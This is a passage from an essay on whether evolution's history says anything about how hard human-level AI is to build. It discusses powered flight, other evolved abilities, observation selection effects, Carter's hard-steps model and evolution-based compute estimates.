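- A brain with no inborn drives might be very capable but would not direct its owner towards survival and reproduction. Much of the brain's complexity may control what we want rather than what we can do.

If brains would be complex whether or not a crude design could do the same work, then by the Law of Likelihood their complexity is not evidence that AI is hard to build. Their complexity also doesn't show that a crude design exists.

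Kokotajlo thinks anyone who argues from a property of the brain must also show that AI needs the property and that people will not work out how to produce it soon after they have enough computing power. In the 1890s, a sceptic about flying machines could have pointed out that birds used energy very efficiently and steered through the air by methods nobody understood. Aeroplanes turned out not to need that efficiency. They did need a way to steer, but inventors found one.

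Kokotajlo sketches an argument about learning from few examples that would meet both conditions. Running a company or designing a new chip provides few chances to practise, and mistakes are expensive, so an AI that learned slowly might never become good at it. If larger networks improved too slowly to close the gap, and researchers had already spent decades looking for a better method, we would have some reason to expect a long delay. Kokotajlo thought this was a good form of argument, but he had not checked its claims and suspected that some were false. Checking them requires evidence about machines, and evolutionary history adds little.

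### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo also suspected that inventors could not achieve powered flight until their engines produced about as much power for their weight as bird muscle. He first checked the Wright brothers' engine, which was close. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for other engines. Their power-to-weight ratios improved over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched those of birds. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

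More power helps because it lets cruder designs work. If an engine were a hundred times as powerful for its weight, an inventor could put rotors on the ends of a simple U-shaped craft and ignore most of what makes a wing efficient. Some designs would still fail, as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have even with a stronger engine. But when more designs work, people need less skill or luck to find one. Kokotajlo expects larger networks and longer training to make the search for a working AI easier in the same way.

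Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. The figure for birds comes from a single species, though Kokotajlo doubts that others differ much. For many steam engines, only the weight of the whole locomotive was available, which lowers the engine's apparent power-to-weight ratio. If the engine was half the weight, as Kokotajlo guesses, the true ratio was twice the one he plotted. He thinks none of this changes the overall picture. He calls flight weak evidence about AI and would like a wider study of whether it was typical.

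The Wright brothers thought the main obstacle to flight was control rather than engine power. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright told engineers that people already knew how to build light enough engines but could not yet balance and steer a flying machine, and that every other difficulty was minor. He mentioned an earlier machine that had shown it could lift itself off the ground and keep up a speed of 30 to 40 miles per hour, but crashed because its operators could not control it. Langley's engine was also more powerful for its weight than the Wrights' own, but his machine still fell into the river.

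So a good engine was not enough. But the Wrights learned to control an aircraft within a few years, and a powerful engine makes control easier because the pilot has spare power when something goes wrong. Both accounts could be correct. An invention that needs both good engines and good steering will arrive soon after the later of the two, which can then look like the only one that mattered.

Flight also doesn't require muscle as powerful for its weight as a bird's. In 1979 a pedal-powered aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, crossed the English Channel. Kokotajlo estimates that a fit person's muscles produce only about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. Very light materials and a better design made up the difference. The power an aircraft needs therefore depends on how well it is designed, and matching birds was roughly enough for the designs people could manage around 1900.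 Similarly, computers as powerful as a brain might be more than enough for a good AI design but far too weak for a poor one.

### Whether birds or planes fly better

Once people can build something that does a natural job, we can compare its performance with nature's. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, measured the energy that two animals and ten machines use to fly. One measure is mass times distance per unit of energy, which credits a flier for carrying more weight. The other is distance per unit of energy. The table gives the middle estimates for some of these fliers.

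| Flier | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model plane that crossed the Atlantic | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 112 | 1,490 |

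Whether machines or animals fly more efficiently depends on the measure. The 747 is about three times as efficient as the butterfly at moving mass, but the butterfly travels about 170 million times as far on the same energy, mainly because it weighs only about 0.6 grams. An airline would choose the first measure because it has to carry heavy loads, while a butterfly only has to move itself. The Zephyr is the best machine on both measures. It beats the albatross, the best animal on the first, by a factor of 50, but loses to the butterfly, the best animal on the second, by a factor of roughly 200.

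The Zephyr's score needs an explanation. For steady, level flight:

Mass × distance / energy = (efficiency of the engine × lift-to-drag ratio) / *g*

The lift-to-drag ratio is the amount of lift an aircraft gets for each unit of air resistance, and *g* is the strength of gravity, about 9.8 m/s². Multiplying the 747's score by 9.8 gives about 6, which fits a lift-to-drag ratio of about 18 and engines that turn a third of the fuel's energy into useful work. The same calculation for the Zephyr gives about 1,100, which is the lift-to-drag ratio it would need even with a perfect motor. The best gliders reach only about 70.

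The Zephyr's score reflects sunlight more than good aerodynamics, because the comparison leaves out energy that a flier collects from the sun or wind along the way. The Zephyr has solar panels, and AI Impacts cites a 2018 flight that lasted almost 26 days. The albatross benefits too, since it takes much of its energy from the wind. Without the Zephyr, the albatross would lead on the first measure, and the butterfly's lead on the second would grow from about 200 times to about 11,000 times. *Flights of wonder*, an account of the project that seems to predate the Zephyr's addition in 2022, concluded that evolution had mostly won.

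The animal figures are also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* estimates that the butterfly flies 100,000 to 600,000 metres per kilojoule, and describes its estimates as very rough. AI Impacts treats the comparison as weak evidence of what engineers or evolution could achieve, because it covers few fliers and none was optimised for just one of these measures. An albatross, for example, also has to find food and raise a chick. Other reasonable tests, such as hovering, turning sharply or landing, might rank the fliers differently again.

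The Wright Flyer's low score is more useful for judging engineering difficulty. On the first measure, it was about 50 times worse than an albatross and five times worse than a butterfly, but it could still fly. Engineers had improved the figure about fifteenfold by the time of the 747, though aeroplanes were useful long before that. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that people can reproduce an ability without matching the efficiency of the animals that have it.

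### Why flight is an easy case

Flight is a poor test of the pessimistic inference because powered flight evolved at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. A pessimist who judges difficulty by the number of independent origins would have expected flight to be fairly easy to engineer. The Wrights' success therefore counts against the editorial's reasoning from how long evolution took, but not against inferring difficulty from a single origin.

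Success in flight is also easy to recognise because the machine stays in the air. An inventor can test a wing in a wind tunnel before building the rest of the aircraft. Intelligence has no equally simple test outside fields such as mathematics, so developers can spend years raising a score without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

### Other abilities that evolved often, once or never

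To test whether the number of times an ability evolved predicts how hard it is to engineer, we need to include abilities that evolved less often than flight. The table gives the usual biological counts, some of which are uncertain because early forms may have left no trace.

| Ability | Known independent origins | Engineering history |
|---|---|---|
| Camera-type eyes | Several, including those of vertebrates, octopuses and some spiders | Photographs in the 1820s; digital cameras in the 1970s |
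| Echolocation (finding objects by their echoes) | Several, including those of bats, toothed whales and some birds | Sonar in the 1910s |
| Powered flight | Four | 1903 |
| Wheels for travelling over land | None | More than 5,000 years ago |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | One | Partly matched: solar panels can power the splitting of water, but making food this way remains expensive |
| Nitrogen fixation | Probably one | Laboratory success in 1909; factory production in 1913 |
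| Self-reproduction from raw materials | One that survives | No complete machine can do it |

Wheels are the clearest exception to the rule that what evolution rarely produces is hard to engineer. No animal has them, although some bacteria swim by rotating a tail with a tiny motor, so rotation is possible in living things. A wheel has to turn freely on its axle, which would twist any blood vessel or nerve that ran into it. A partly formed wheel would also be little use, and so would a complete one on ground covered with rocks and roots. People can make a wheel out of dead wood, finish it before using it and clear a road. McCarthy had this kind of case in mind when he said that engineers can use designs that evolution cannot.

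Nitrogen fixation is a better match for intelligence, because it evolved and is extremely useful. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are tightly joined in pairs that most organisms can't separate. Certain microbes can, using an enzyme that probably evolved once and then spread as microbes exchanged genes. In 1909, the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen with a metal catalyst. The industrial process uses high pressure and temperatures of several hundred degrees, which would kill the microbes, so it could not have evolved through small changes to a living cell.

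How well engineers have matched nature depends on what they are trying to copy. They can fix nitrogen on a huge scale, but not as cheaply as they would like at ordinary temperatures and pressures. In photosynthesis, plants use sunlight to split water, release oxygen and build sugar from carbon dioxide. Solar panels usually capture a larger share of the sunlight than plants do and can run equipment that splits water, but they don't grow from seeds or make cheap sugar. Engineers likewise have more freedom if human-level intelligence means the ability to solve the problems people solve than if it means solving them the way a brain does.

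Self-reproduction fits the pessimistic inference best. However, natural selection could not have produced the first reproducer, because selection requires reproduction. The single known origin is therefore evidence about early chemistry rather than about how well selection searches. Life may also have originated more than once, with existing life consuming or outcompeting the newcomers.

In this small set, the number of times an ability evolved is a poor predictor of how early people engineered it. People used wheels thousands of years before they had photography or sonar, and they learned to fix nitrogen within a few years of learning to fly. Dates are only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because an ability may come late if nobody wanted it earlier or if it depended on another field. Sonar became valuable when ships needed to detect icebergs and submarines, and photography wasn't possible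 until the right chemistry was available.

In the earlier calculation, the strength of the pessimistic inference depended on the share of things easy for engineers that are hard for selection. Engineers have at least partly matched six of the abilities in the table, and three of those six evolved once or never. If we counted all six as easy for engineers and those three as hard for selection, the share would be 50%. With the other numbers unchanged, rarity would then raise the probability that intelligence is hard to build from 0.5 to about 0.62, compared with 0.82 when the share is 10%.

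That figure is only illustrative. Some of the three may be rare for reasons other than difficulty. Wheels might seldom help an animal even if selection could produce them, and the first photosynthesisers may have prevented others from evolving. Flight also counts as "easy" only in a loose sense, since people attempted it for centuries. Still, the pessimist's argument requires the share to be low, and these examples give no reason to think it is.

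Engineers' success seems to depend more on how much of the natural system they have to copy. They have done well when they could isolate one function and supply the power and materials from outside, but badly when the machine also had to grow, repair itself and reproduce. Human-level intelligence doesn't require any of those three, which is a reason for optimism. But it is a broader function than making ammonia, and engineers may not be able to isolate its parts as easily.

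### Artificial organs and other artefacts

A more systematic comparison would measure how far artefacts fall short of their natural counterparts. One informal set of estimates does this for artificial organs, solar panels, cameras, robot arms and computer chips. It appears to be the document that Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The estimates suggest that artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass to match the performance of the natural version. The cost of making them adds a further factor of 100 to 10,000.

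The calculation for kidneys shows how approximate these numbers are. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages around 170 watts. Kidneys make up about 0.5% of the body's mass, and the estimate assumes that they use a similar share of its energy, about half a watt. On that assumption, the machine would use about 340 times as much energy as the kidneys. But kidneys are unusually active organs, and physiologists put their energy use at closer to 6 watts, which would reduce the ratio to about 30.

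Other gaps vary widely. By these estimates, artificial hearts use 10 to 100 times as much energy as real ones, and cameras perform 1,000 to 10,000 times worse overall than the eye for the same power. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than plants but take about 10,000 times as long to produce as much energy as went into making them. This last result depends on converting the price of a solar panel into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, an odd method that counts wages and company profits as if they were electricity. According to the document, such conversions could overstate evolution's advantage by a factor of about ten.

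The computing estimates compare the brain with the V100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2017. The initial estimate is that the brain is about 300 times as efficient, but this falls to between 10 and 100 times because the chip does some work that a copy of the brain might not need. Chips have improved since 2017, so the gap should now be smaller. According to Alexander, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used the comparison in a 2020 report when she assumed that a machine would need about ten times as much computation as a brain to match it.

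Her assumption is reasonable only if the gap between natural and artificial designs is similar across fields. It might be similar if evolution and engineers both fall far short of the best possible designs, and how close each gets depends mainly on how powerful its search is. The gap might then be about the same for a heart as for a brain. But the estimates already range from better than nature to 10,000 times worse, depending on the artefact and the measure. A fair test would choose the measures in advance, cover many more artefacts, and check whether the gaps were also similar across fields in, say, 1950 and 2000.

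Even a reliable figure would measure only the resources an artefact uses, not how hard it was to invent. The Wright Flyer and the dialysis machine were inefficient, but people still had to discover how to build them.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

The organs in such a comparison are mostly the ones that engineers have managed to copy. Nobody has built a machine that does everything a liver does, partly because researchers do not understand all the liver's functions well enough to specify one. For some other organs, a replacement that used 100 times as much energy would be useless to a patient, so companies have little reason to develop one. Leaving out these cases makes engineers look more capable than they are. It also makes the gaps between organs and devices look more alike, because a device that fell far short of the organ would seldom reach the market.

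Lists of famous inventions have a similar bias. Flight comes to mind as a comparison with AI because it succeeded after prominent people said it would fail. The failures are less memorable, and many involve abilities that nobody has tried very hard to reproduce.

What a list shows also depends on when it was made. In 1850, it would have shown that people could make wheels and take photographs but could not fly, find objects by their echoes or fix nitrogen from the air. Engineers managed all three within about seventy years, so a reader who had concluded that the cleverest products of evolution were beyond them would have been wrong. Self-reproduction and the liver are unsolved on today's list, but engineers may have solved them by 2100, or they may not.

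A better approach is to choose the problems before looking at the results. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed to do roughly this with 32 candidate problems, including swimming, jumping, pumping blood, detecting sound and storing energy. For each one, the group planned to record how long engineers took to go from half of nature's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it, and how closely the first successful machine resembled the natural design. The more alike the answers were across problems, the more confidently the group would apply them to AI.

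By the end of 2024, the project had produced no overall results. It might have shown whether flight was typical of physical problems, but none of its 32 candidates involves learning, reasoning or language. Applying the results to intelligence would have required a reason to think that mental abilities are about as hard for engineers to reproduce as physical ones.

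## How does our own existence bias the evidence?

Our evidence about how intelligence evolved leaves out the planets where it never did, because nobody is there to notice. Whether intelligence arises on one living planet in ten or one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, everyone who wonders about its origin lives on a planet where it arose. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that exists because observations can be made only from places that have observers.

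Every observer would find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, whether or not it is hard to evolve. By the Law of Likelihood, this finding therefore favours neither hypothesis, so we cannot infer from it alone that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

Most evolved traits don't have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with the natural sonar of animals such as bats. Suppose one theory implies that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilisations, and another implies 90%. Finding sonar on Earth is 90 times as likely under the second theory, so it is good evidence that sonar is fairly easy to evolve. This inference works only because a civilisation can arise without sonar. We could not have evolved without nervous systems and complex cells, so we would find them in our past however improbable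 they were.

The argument assumes a very large universe. The observable universe contains perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> stars at most, so at odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup> it would almost certainly contain no observers. If nothing lay beyond it, our existence would be excellent evidence against such odds. But the universe may extend much further, perhaps without end, and then observers would evolve somewhere even at those odds.

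### Ten people or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and cannot contact the others. You know all this, and you then learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

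Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your reference class, a group such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Here the class is everyone in the rooms.

1. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely.
2. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
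3. The probability of heads is therefore (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.

Shulman and Bostrom combine self-sampling with an extra principle, the Self-Indication Assumption. It holds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist.

1. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads. Before you learn your room number, the probability of tails is therefore 100/101 and that of heads is 1/101.
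2. Your room number favours heads by a factor of a hundred, as before.
3. The two factors cancel, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

Each rule has a weakness. The self-sampling answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number provides no information and the answer is 1/2 again. There is no agreed way to choose the class.

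Self-indication avoids this problem, and Shulman gives an example that makes it seem natural. A radio station tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails much more likely. But people who don't get a call still exist and can notice that, unlike people who are never created. Self-indication also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, it requires anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain that we live in one.

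### The two rules applied to intelligence

Suppose someone starts by giving a 50% probability to the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life, and 50% to the hypothesis that it evolves on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Under self-sampling, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, learning that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't change these probabilities, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true.

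With self-indication, the easier hypothesis becomes 10<sup>999</sup> times as likely as the harder one, because it implies more observers by the same factor. No realistic evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biological evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, someone who accepted self-indication should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

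Self-indication seems to favour a moderate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly often but typically takes several billion years, over the easiest evolution imaginable. It counts only observers who, like us, live on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation and see no sign of anyone else. If intelligence usually evolved within a hundred million years, few civilisations would arise as late as ours.

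This would strongly support the optimists, but it rests almost entirely on a disputed principle rather than on biology. Anyone who wants the answer to depend on the evidence has to use self-sampling or a similar principle. Shulman suggests treating Earth as a random choice from all planets with civilisations. We should then ignore events that must occur in the history of every such planet, and look for things that could have turned out differently.

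The bias also affects estimates of how much computation evolution needed. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence evolves on very few planets, engineers might have to simulate vast numbers of planets to repeat the process reliably.

### Animals outside the human line

Every civilisation must find that at least one line of descent, its own, led to intelligence, but it need not find clever animals on other branches. Our existence therefore doesn't bias the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants.

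The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools and signal to one another visually. Our line split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe how Betty, a crow without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. They also cite a review that ranks elephants with the non-human great apes.

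Complex cognition is found on several distant branches of the animal tree, so it is very unlikely that getting there from the first nervous systems required extraordinary luck. If it had, we should have found such cognition only among our own ancestors and close relatives.

To illustrate with invented numbers how much this should change an overall judgement, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that evolving human-level intelligence required extraordinary luck, and splits that 50% among the points in evolution where the obstacle might have been.

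| Where the obstacle lay | Before considering other animals | After |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first nervous systems | 20% | 24% |
| Between the first nervous systems and complex animal cognition | 15% | about 0% |
| Between complex animal cognition and human-level intelligence | 15% | 18% |
| Nowhere | 50% | 59% |

The chance that luck was necessary falls from 50% to about 41%. Engineers should be more encouraged than this drop suggests, because they can ignore many of the earliest obstacles, such as the origin of multicellular life. In the table, the chance of an obstacle after the first nervous systems falls from 30% to 18%. But all of that 18% lies between clever animals and humans, where we have no second case to examine.

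### What the other animals may share with us

Distant branches are not fully independent, because they started from the same ancestor. In a published exchange with the economist Robin Hanson (Inference, 2022), the astrobiologist Lineweaver described a debate over whether similar traits in separate lineages come from strong selection for those traits or from features of their common ancestors. Both could contribute. For example, animals evolved many kinds of eye, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had.

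Something similar could be true of brains. The worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually good kind of neuron, or a way of wiring neurons together that happened to work in much larger brains. Octopuses and crows would have inherited that feature too, so we couldn't learn from their intelligence whether it was extremely improbable. Shulman and Bostrom take this possibility more seriously than luck with geology or asteroids, which engineers would seldom have to reproduce. Some biologists think comb jellies evolved neurons separately from other animals. If they did, neurons themselves were probably not the lucky feature, though the wiring could still have been.

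Birds and mammals may also share some more recent luck. Mammal brains grew larger after an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs. If the dinosaurs had also kept birds out of ways of life that rewarded intelligence, crows, elephants and humans would all owe their brains partly to the asteroid impact. That would affect how often intelligence evolves, but not how hard it is to design.

Animals such as the octopus may also be a poor guide to human-level intelligence, because their ways of solving problems might never work for language or mathematics, however large their brains became. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use methods that programmers can't easily adapt to other tasks. The less we think an animal's abilities could extend to ours, the less we can learn about building human-level AI from the repeated evolution of those abilities.

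### Why the first civilisation would find itself alone

The absence of another species with human-level intelligence doesn't necessarily mean that it is a long step from crows or apes to that level. Humans would probably have prevented any later rival from emerging, as Shulman and Bostrom noted. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our extinct relatives before one lineage drove the others out.

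Even without this, the first civilisation would probably find no other species at its level, because evolution is slow compared with the time a species needs to start asking questions. Suppose that, once clever animals exist, one of their lineages reaches human level every 30 million years on average. The chance that a second arrives within 300,000 years of the first (roughly the age of our species) is about 1%. If the average wait is 300 million years, the chance is 0.1%. We would expect to be alone in either case, so the fact that we are alone hardly helps us decide which average is right.

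The time it took for human-like intelligence to first appear is more informative. Lineweaver notes that animals evolved separately for tens of millions of years on continents where humans had no ancestors, and none of them became like us. The bias doesn't explain this, because a civilisation could have arisen on one of those continents long before us. If human-like intelligence evolved quickly and easily almost anywhere, one probably would have. But it could also have taken this long because intelligence gave animals little advantage.

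### Late arrival and hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of our arrival to argue that intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on a planet like Earth. He compared how long intelligence took to evolve here with how long a planet stays habitable. The average time evolution would need on a planet that stayed habitable indefinitely is unknown. That time depends on biology, while the habitable period depends mostly on the Sun, so Carter saw no reason for the two to be similar.

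Quantities with unrelated causes seldom have similar values. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) compares the length of Earth's year with the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides. Only 38 half-lives, or 1.3%, are within a factor of ten of one year. Nobody can calculate a similar probability for intelligence, because there is no list of possible evolutionary timescales.

Carter considered three possibilities for how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. If it takes much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should have appeared when Earth was young. If it takes about as long, the match is an odd coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it while still habitable. Carter preferred the third explanation and proposed that our evolution included one or more "hard steps", transitions whose expected waiting time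 exceeds the habitable period.

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) showed how such steps would affect the record. Shulman and Bostrom quote its example of someone who has one hour to open five locks in turn by trial and error. Without the time limit, the locks would take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful attempts, the two easiest locks take about their usual time. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, the two hardest take 0.24 hours each, and 0.24 hours are left at the end.

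The 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour lock because difficulty affects how often a hard lock opens within the hour, but has little effect on when it opens if it does. Whether a lock has one chance in a thousand or one in a million of opening during the hour, it is about as likely to open in the first minute as in the last. So if a step was hard enough, we can't use the time it took on Earth to work out how hard it was.

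We can, however, use the time left over to limit the number of steps. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so we arrived about 80% of the way through. Among planets that complete all *n* steps, the share that finish at least this early is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>:

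| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish in the first 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | About one in five billion |

Carter at first allowed only one or two steps because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun shone steadily, about ten billion years. Later climate models shortened that period, so more steps fitted the timing, and he revisited the question in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Shulman puts the likely number between zero and seven. With seven steps, about one successful planet in five would still finish as early as ours, so seven isn't a strict limit, but the model rules out hundreds of steps.

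This rules out the possibility that intelligence was hard to evolve because it required a long series of lucky accidents throughout the history of brains, but it doesn't limit how hard any single step was. If seven steps each had odds of about one in 10<sup>143</sup>, intelligence would still evolve on only about one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

The model also makes it unlikely that many hard steps happened recently. Suppose there were four, and the last occurred recently in the human lineage. The other three were equally likely to have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the last 65 million years is about 4%, and in the last 600 million years, roughly the age of nervous systems, about 35%. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that there has been at most one hard step since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. But the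 timing can't rule out one such step, and even one could make intelligence hard to engineer.

Some kinds of bad luck don't affect the timing. Hanson calls a hard step a "try-try" step because evolution can keep trying until it succeeds. In a "try-once" step, evolution settles into one of several states and stays there. If nervous systems always evolve quickly but only one planet in a million gets a kind that can support human-level intelligence, the successful planets will have the same timetable as if every planet got the right kind. Catastrophes can also undo a step already taken, and *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the hard-step model to include them.

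### Did the Earth cause the delay?

Carter rejected fast evolution partly because he could think of nothing that would have greatly delayed our arrival. Mills and colleagues suggest that the slow build-up of oxygen did so. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long term. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less. Each of these steps may therefore have been likely once conditions allowed it.

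Mills and colleagues also doubt that improbability explains why the proposed hard steps seem to have happened only once. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in photosynthetic bacteria over a billion years ago. Biologists widely treated this as a single event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic bacteria separately, only 90–140 million years ago. It has just three known photosynthetic species. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have discovered them.

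Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that any one step might have been delayed until conditions were right, but thinks Mills and colleagues leave the overall pattern unexplained. The major changes in the history of life are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are similar in length to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce that pattern, and Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

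The spacing of the candidate steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers partly choose the steps to fit it. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) requires candidates to be well spaced and discards groups of events that happened close together. By Mills and colleagues' figures, the gaps between the five most popular candidates average 0.84 billion years with a standard deviation of 0.2–0.4 billion, which is more regular than random hard steps would usually be.

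Watson accepts that the planet caused long delays, but thinks hard steps remain plausible. If Δ is the total delay after earlier steps, *n* the number of hard steps and *H* the habitable period, the expected time of the last step is:

(*nH* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

Four hard steps best fit our arrival 80% of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, assuming no delays. If delays total 1.5 billion years, the best fit drops to between two and three steps.

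Much of this dispute concerns photosynthesis and complex cells, which engineers don't have to build. The last step, the evolution of a technological species, is more relevant to them. Oxygen may explain why no such species appeared before 400 million years ago, but it doesn't explain the wait since then. Watson sees no fundamental reason why one could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years, so he counts the combination of traits that separates us from other animals as an unlikely step.

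Even if he is right, the expected wait could be long because workable designs are scarce, which would hinder engineers too, or for a reason that wouldn't, such as intelligence adding little to fitness.

### One hard part joined to an easy one

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post, conjectures that finding a program with general intelligence is intractable because the search grows exponentially with the length of the program. If so, evolution had too few trials to succeed without extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe it would still succeed somewhere, and we would find ourselves in one of those places. The fact that we evolved could therefore be compatible with general intelligence being intractable to engineer.

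Human intelligence appeared quickly once our ancestors separated from other apes, which doesn't look like one long, improbable search. The author explains this by dividing intelligence into an easy module, E, which ordinary selection can improve, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity. In this account, our ape-like ancestors had an early version of E connected to a crude substitute for H that worked only in a narrow range of situations. Then H appeared through an enormous stroke of luck and replaced the substitute, and selection rapidly adapted E to use it.

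If this happened, clever animals would be poor evidence about AI, because they would all lack H. Engineers could not expect to find H by searching, so they would have to copy it from the human brain. They could then improve only E.

The scenario fits the timing, but the author designed it to, and other explanations fit equally well. Several readers attacked the conjecture about search. One pointed out that a problem can be impossibly slow to solve for very long programs but still manageable at the length that human-level intelligence requires. Another thought that chimpanzees already have so many of our mental abilities that any hard step must have come earlier. The author conceded the first point and later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

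The scenario also requires H to be useless until it is nearly complete. If partial versions gave any advantage, H could have evolved gradually through selection without extraordinary luck, and engineers could also try to build it in stages.

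## Does the computation evolution spent limit what engineers need?

Engineers who could rerun evolution's search on a computer would need to know how much computing power the search takes, but not which of its steps were hard. The evolution anchor is an estimate of that computing power, based on the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. Forecasters use it as a high estimate of the computation needed to build human-level AI.

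The estimates use two units that are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. A computer that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS for a year performs about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals because scoring the candidates is usually the most expensive part of an evolutionary algorithm. To score a candidate brain, a computer might have to simulate how it develops, learns and thinks, which takes more computation for a larger brain. Their estimate has four steps:

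1. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, insects would have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total. This is deliberately high, since most insects are smaller.
2. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Humans before farming contributed fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> of these.
3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOPS. The most detailed models take about ten billion, while models that treat groups of neurons as single units might need only 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron.
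4. To fit a billion years of evolution into a one-year run, the computer has to work a billion times faster than life did.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS. The high end follows from their figures, but the low end should be 10<sup>34</sup> (10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10<sup>9</sup>), a thousand times what they printed. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. After a century at that pace, they would reach about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOPS, which matches the printed low end but is a thousand times too slow for the corrected one. The correction therefore strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's argument that a century would not be enough.

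A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the whole run would take between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP. A ten-year run on a computer a tenth as fast would take the same total.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate. She wanted to forecast when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took our average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed 10<sup>21</sup> such animals alive at a time, each performing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS. Nervous systems have existed for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, so:

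10<sup>21</sup> animals × 10<sup>4</sup> FLOPS × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

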